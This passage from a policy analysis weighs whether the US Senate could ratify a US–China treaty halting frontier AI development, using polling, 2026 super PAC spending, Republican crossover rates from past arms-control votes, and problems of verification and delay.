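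Generals, scientists and business groups supported the three failed treaties, but nobody like Bannon or Beck did. Populist and religious conservatives more often opposed them. Phyllis Schlafly's Eagle Forum helped stall the Law of the Sea convention, and home-schooling parents led the campaign against the Disabilities Convention. If conservatives of this kind wanted an AI halt, they could persuade Republican senators who ignored the Joint Chiefs and the Chamber of Commerce.

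But the 2025 statement did not mention China or inspectors. Someone who signed it out of distrust of Silicon Valley might distrust an international council just as much, and could support a domestic ban while opposing the treaty.

### What the AI companies want

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. None of the earlier treaties had this kind of support. The closest parallel is the three directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999, who supported the test ban only with safeguards and only when senators pressed them. The AI employees volunteered their support, but it was for the means to slow development, not for a halt.

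In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

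Parts of this plan would help a treaty. Evaluators inside the companies could later work alongside treaty inspectors, and a government that had blocked one training run would know how to block others. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and a 90-day wait is very different from a halt that might last decades. Opponents of the test ban quoted the laboratory directors' doubts. Senators opposed to a halt would likewise quote Amodei's remarks against a pause, and they could truthfully say that even the industry's best-known advocate of caution thought a halt went too far.

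### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two rival networks:

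- Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, although Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed the call for a slowdown.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported.

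The networks' biggest fight was in June, over a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had cowritten New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for that cause.

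After that, the networks became more cautious. When Sledge analyzed their spending in late October, only 5 percent had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

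The model for this kind of spending is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that tries to punish the industry's critics and reward its supporters in both parties. Fairshake had a poor year too. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, but he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. White argues that these groups get much of their influence from politicians' fear of them, and that the results have weakened that fear. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

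A senator who supported a treaty would therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money than they would have had a year ago. But the two networks were fighting over how to regulate AI companies, not over whether to stop them. A halt would hurt both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could unite the two networks' donors. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which would buy a lot of advertising in the few states whose senators would decide the outcome. The industry can also lobby senators directly, as it did against Tom Cotton's bill to track chips.

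### What the polls found

Fear of AI crosses party lines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another survey, 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

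More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47 percent chose to slow down, while 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same preference among Americans that month. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most voters prefer safety measures to an outright ban.

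The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) is only an apparent exception. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe, but nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have said yes to both. When Quinnipiac made people choose, more chose to slow down. Even support for a milder idea, government oversight, ranged from 59 to 78 percent in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, depending on how the question described it.

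None of these polls included a question about a mutual halt with China. The nearest equivalent is a question about a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire without human control, in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents first read arguments for and against the treaty, including the warning that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Most found the arguments against it convincing, but three-quarters still favored the treaty. This is more reassuring for treaty supporters than an ordinary poll, because respondents had already heard some of the arguments opponents would make. But support had fallen from 81 percent the year before, and a halt to AI development would require much more of the United States than a ban on one kind of weapon.

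Republican voters also like the idea of Trump negotiating with China about AI, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the polling firm Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the question described Trump making China accept American rules and the United States setting the global standard. No real treaty would look like that, so the result mainly shows that Republicans would trust Trump to bargain.

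| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | Sept. 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes | D 76%, R 54% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 2026, adults | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or another option? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | – |
| Mousicos | Sept. 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed | – |
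| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% yes | D 88%, R 83% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July–Aug. 2025, 1,202 adults | Should the US work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons? | 74% yes | D 77%, R 75% |
| ARI | May 2026, 750 Republican voters | Should Trump negotiate an agreement that holds China to American AI rules? | 77% yes, 9% no | Republicans only |
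| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very | D 34%, R 54% |

#### How much voters care about China

Polls differ on whether Americans would accept falling behind China for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. But in a September poll for Politico, respondents were split on slowing down if it meant falling behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters cared particularly about staying ahead.

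The wording of the questions explains some of the difference. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful AI development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), but the question didn't ask them to accept losing to those countries. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked how people would feel if adversaries like China were winning, and 69 percent said they would be concerned (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). Each side in a treaty campaign could truthfully quote a poll in its favor.

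A treaty would, in principle, spare voters this choice, because China would stop too. How persuasive they find that depends on whether they trust China. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) found in May that 16 percent of 1,068 adult citizens had a favorable opinion of Xi Jinping and 44 percent an unfavorable one. Opponents who say China would cheat will start with a sympathetic audience, although someone can dislike Xi and still expect him to keep a bargain that suits him.

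The argument that a halt would give up the American lead might not work as well. Only 12 percent of Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent think China is ahead, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). People who think China is ahead won't worry about giving up a lead, but they might worry that a halt would leave the United States permanently in second place, much as critics of SALT II worried about heavy missiles.

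#### The lesson of 1999

In June 1999, 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the test ban, a larger share than backed an AI pause even in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Nearly all Republican senators voted against it anyway, and Jeong's analysis suggests they followed their own ideology more than opinion in their states.

Public support can fall once opponents start campaigning. Support for SALT II fell sharply during 1979, as people learned what the treaty contained. Most Americans have never heard an argument about Chinese inspectors in American data centers, so current polls probably overstate the support a treaty would have by the time of a vote.

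AI might matter more to voters than nuclear testing did. It already affects their jobs and towns, and in 2026 it influenced what candidates attacked each other about. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority in its AI policy. A halt would remove much of the reason to build new data centers, so treaty supporters could look for allies among people who are fighting a data center near their homes, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

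Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

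## How many Republican votes would a halt need, and do the old treaties predict them?

If all 56 members of the new Democratic caucus voted for an AI halt treaty, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or 25 percent. Each Democrat who voted no would add one to that number. In three of five disputed treaty votes under Democratic presidents between 1997 and 2022, more than a quarter of Republicans voted yes, so the number of votes needed would not by itself make the treaty hopeless. Democrats last had a larger majority, with 58 seats, in the Senate that approved New START, according to Newsday's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

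But an AI halt would be least like the treaties that won the most Republican votes. The 56 Democrats will also serve under a Republican president, so votes held under Democratic presidents are an imperfect guide to how this Senate would vote.

### Past crossover rates applied to 44 Republicans

For each of the five votes, the table applies the crossover rate to 44 Republicans and adds the Democratic votes. A total of 67 or more means approval if every senator votes.

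| Rate taken from | Republicans voting yes | Total if all 56 Democrats vote yes | Total if 5 Democrats vote no | Total if 10 Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1999 | 3 | 59 | 54 | 49 |
| Disabilities Convention, 2012 | 8 | 64 | 59 | 54 |
| New START, 2010 | 14 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 19 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 23 | 79 | 74 | 69 |

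At the New START rate, the treaty could lose up to three Democratic votes and still pass. At the Kigali rate it could lose up to eight, and at the Chemical Weapons Convention rate up to 12. At the other two rates, it would fail even if every Democrat voted for it.

The Law of the Sea convention never got a vote, so it has no crossover rate, but the 2012 pledges set an upper limit. Because 34 of 47 Republicans pledged to oppose it, at most 13, or 28 percent, could have supported it. The same share of 44 Republicans is 12, one more than a united Democratic caucus would need to approve a halt. Opposition on the scale that stopped the convention in 2012 might therefore fall just short of blocking one in 2027.

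### How reliable are the rates?

The individual figures are robust. The test ban rate gives about three votes out of 44 whether or not Robert Smith is counted as a Republican. The list *Party Switchers* records him as an independent from July to November 1999.

The New START rate depends on whether absent senators are counted. Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010) reports 13 Republicans in favor and three absent. The rate is 31 percent of all 42 Republicans, which gives 14 votes, or 33 percent of the 39 who voted, which gives 15. Even with 15, the treaty would be one vote short if five Democrats defected. But if three Republican opponents missed the vote, the treaty would need only 65 votes, which 51 Democrats and 14 Republicans would provide.

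A more serious problem is that there are only five votes, and the rates vary widely. The share of Republicans voting yes fell from 53 percent in 1997 to 7 percent in 1999, in nearly the same Senate. The average of the five is about 31 percent, but it mostly reflects which treaties happened to come up. Presidents also tend to hold back treaties they expect to lose, so the rates come from treaties that somebody thought could pass.

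The columns for Democratic defections also call for caution. No Democrat voted no in any of the five votes, although Robert Byrd answered "present" on the test ban. If ten Democrats opposed an AI treaty, they would probably do so over something that also worried Republicans, such as a weak inspection system or a new dispute with China. It is hard to imagine such a treaty still winning 23 Republicans. It would look more like SALT II, which had doubters in both parties.

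The 44 remaining Republicans may also differ from the 53 who served before them. A party that loses nine seats usually loses them in competitive states, so a larger share of its remaining senators come from safely conservative ones. But not all of the defeated senators were likely to support a treaty. Dan Sullivan, who lost in Alaska, had voted against the Kigali Amendment.

### A treaty from Trump or from a successor

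The new Senate sits until January 2029, the month Donald Trump's term ends. Unless he leaves office early, any treaty these senators consider will come from him, and the count will be quite different.

If Trump submitted a halt treaty and all 44 Republicans supported it, he would need 23 of the 56 Democrats. If only half of the Republicans did, he would need 45 Democrats. Under George H.W. Bush, 88 percent of Republicans voted for START I. At that rate, Trump would get 39 Republicans and need 28 Democrats, half the caucus. Democrats voted overwhelmingly for the arms control treaties of earlier Republican presidents. Some might refuse to give Trump a victory, or suspect him of trading away chips to get it, but he could lose many of them and still reach 67 votes.

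Several people who want a treaty have therefore aimed their arguments at Trump. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders urged the "great deal maker" to do with Xi Jinping what Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, also appealed to Trump's reputation for making deals. Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for international control of AI, thinks the window for a treaty is "narrow but real" because some of Trump's closest advisers are anxious about the technology. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against ruling out the two leaders.

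However, Trump once called off the signing of an order on the voluntary review of new AI models about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare quotes him as saying the order might get in the way when "we're leading China, we're leading everybody." Since he hesitated over voluntary reviews, he is unlikely to propose a mandatory halt unless something frightens him.

He might also make an agreement with Xi without asking the Senate for a two-thirds vote. Presidents increasingly do this, according to Molly Nixon (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. We can't learn anything about such an agreement from the vote count.

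A Democrat who took office in January 2029 would probably be keener on a treaty but would have a harder time getting it through the Senate. According to The Washington Times, New START was the first arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration to win the Senate's approval. (John F. Kennedy's 1963 test ban isn't counted because it was open to other countries.) The Senate would also be different by then, since about a third of its seats are up for election in November 2028. If Democrats held 50 seats after that election, a treaty would need 17 of the 50 Republicans, or 34 percent, a slightly larger share than New START got.

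### Why AI could be harder

Of the five treaties, the test ban is the most like an AI halt. It was meant to be permanent, critics doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and the United States would have given up something it might later want. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment required little beyond existing law, and New START let the United States keep a large arsenal. If Republicans would vote on a halt much as they did on the most similar treaty, three Republican votes is a more realistic starting point than 23.

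Most research comparing nuclear weapons with AI does not address this question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their main subjects are the early control of new technologies, international strategy, institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Winning over legislators is not among them, although the works discuss several obstacles that senators would raise.

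#### Verification

Researchers disagree most about verification. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that it would not work, comparing AI with the warships that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but they could learn little about what an AI model can do by counting its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The paper concludes that a lawful research program would look the same as an illegal one, so the country that obeyed would fall behind.

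Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. The MIRI draft takes the same approach, so R Street's objection is weaker against it. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controlling chips also can't recover a trained model once someone has copied it, a problem with no close equivalent in nuclear weapons.

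Even if Baker is right, the methods do not exist yet at the scale a treaty would need. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear policy is a satisfactory template for AI, but that humanity cannot yet carry out AI arms control safely. As a small example, Trump and Xi promised in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Senators in 1999 could at least examine plans for the test ban's monitoring network.

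#### Private industry

Hatz finds that researchers often cite the role of private companies in AI as a reason not to copy nuclear policy. Because of that role, senators voting on a treaty would have to weigh its effect on the stock market as well as on national security. Dodge and Hochberg note that the release of one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in one day in January 2025. A treaty that stopped companies from training better models could cause a larger fall. Senators would hear about it from lobbyists and from constituents with retirement savings, and Democrats from states with large technology companies would feel this pressure too.

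#### A trade rival

China is a major trading partner as well as a military rival, while the Soviet Union sold little to Americans, so a senator who doubts China's word has more complaints to draw on. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would cheat, partly because they say it takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent enforcement. Tariffs or farm exports could also become entangled with an AI treaty, as they never did with the INF Treaty.

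But trade gives China more to lose by breaking a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes, to be cautious, that neither side could switch off the other's chips. The main reason to comply would then be reputation, which matters more to a country that wants to keep trading. China's trade with the United States could therefore make a halt harder to approve but easier to maintain.

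### Why AI could be easier

The parties have not settled into fixed positions on AI as they had on arms control by 1999. The clearest sign is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes how the ban's backers tried to save it by shortening it from ten years to five, adding exceptions and renaming it a "temporary pause." This makes forecasts based on old party-line votes less reliable, though a bitter ratification fight could easily push the parties into fixed positions.

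Some AI developers have asked for limits, though not for a halt, which also makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the danger as something made up by people who don't understand the technology.

The shared danger may matter more, because it reduces the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated on the test ban might have ended up with a better warhead. But in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who helped write the MIRI draft argues that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

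Many senators may never be convinced of AI's dangers. Several works Hatz reviewed stress that the world doesn't agree about those dangers the way it agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint.

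Boudreaux and colleagues also draw a lesson from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. An AI halt would face a similar difficulty. A president could tell doubtful Republicans that it would freeze the United States in first place, but if that argument convinced them, it would also give Beijing less reason to sign.

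Researchers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) emphasize the limits of traditional arms control in a race to build AI as capable as people. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful because it can reveal which nuclear policies would fail for AI. In forecasting a vote, the differences that make approval harder should probably count for more than those that make it easier. Senators would have to deal with companies, trade disputes and gaps in verification from the first hearing, while the shared danger would help only if they were persuaded of it.

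### The cost of waiting for a vote

Missiles change slowly enough that a treaty limiting them is still useful a year after it is signed. The MIRI draft's ceiling on training would become less effective during a long wait for a vote, since Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The table applies that estimate to the time between signature and vote for six earlier treaties, assuming that research continued during the wait.

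| Treaty | Months from signature to vote | How many times less computation the same AI model would need by the vote |
|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | 2 | 1.2 |
| INF, 1988 | 6 | 1.7 |
| New START, 2010 | 8 | 2.2 |
| START I, 1992 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 37 | 29 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 51 | 110 |

If an AI treaty took as long as the test ban to get from signing to a vote, a model that needed 29 times the permitted computation at the signing could be trained within the limit by the vote. If the treaty waited for a new president, the computation needed would fall to about a tenth between December 2026 and January 2029. A model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train at the start of that period would take about 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft's limit, by the end.

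Negotiators could plan for this by letting the treaty's council lower the ceiling later. But if senators insisted on approving every amendment, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, each adjustment might need another two-thirds vote.

Even the eight months that New START took is a long time in the AI industry. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. If American companies held back after the signing and Chinese ones didn't, China could catch up before a Senate vote on that schedule. If neither side held back, companies would have a strong reason to rush, because the treaty would hold them at whatever level they had reached when it took effect. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so a developer could finish two in succession before the vote.

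The models would also change between the hearings and the vote. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. Less than five months later, the company reported that a newer model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A disclosure like the first during a ratification campaign would give senators a reason to distrust China, much as the Soviet brigade in Cuba gave them a reason to distrust Moscow. One like the second might persuade some of them that a halt was urgent. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

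A time limit might win some of the senators who would oppose a permanent halt, as James Schlesinger opposed a permanent test ban. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for easing the limits. Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. The shorter notice would reassure a senator who feared being trapped in the treaty, but it would let China leave just as quickly. Companies that expected the limits to end could also spend the final months preparing to race again.

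The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban and the ABM Treaty within three months of their signing, but supporters of both had little trouble finding 67 votes. Even a treaty that passes unanimously can take years. In 1990 the Senate voted 98–0 for a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1976 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*).

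An AI disaster could shorten the process. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously considered plans for controlling atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. That opportunity ended as the Cold War set in, and the Baruch Plan failed. If a similar opportunity arose for AI, a president who had already agreed on a text with China and had a list of willing Republicans would have a much better chance of using it than one who still had to begin negotiations.
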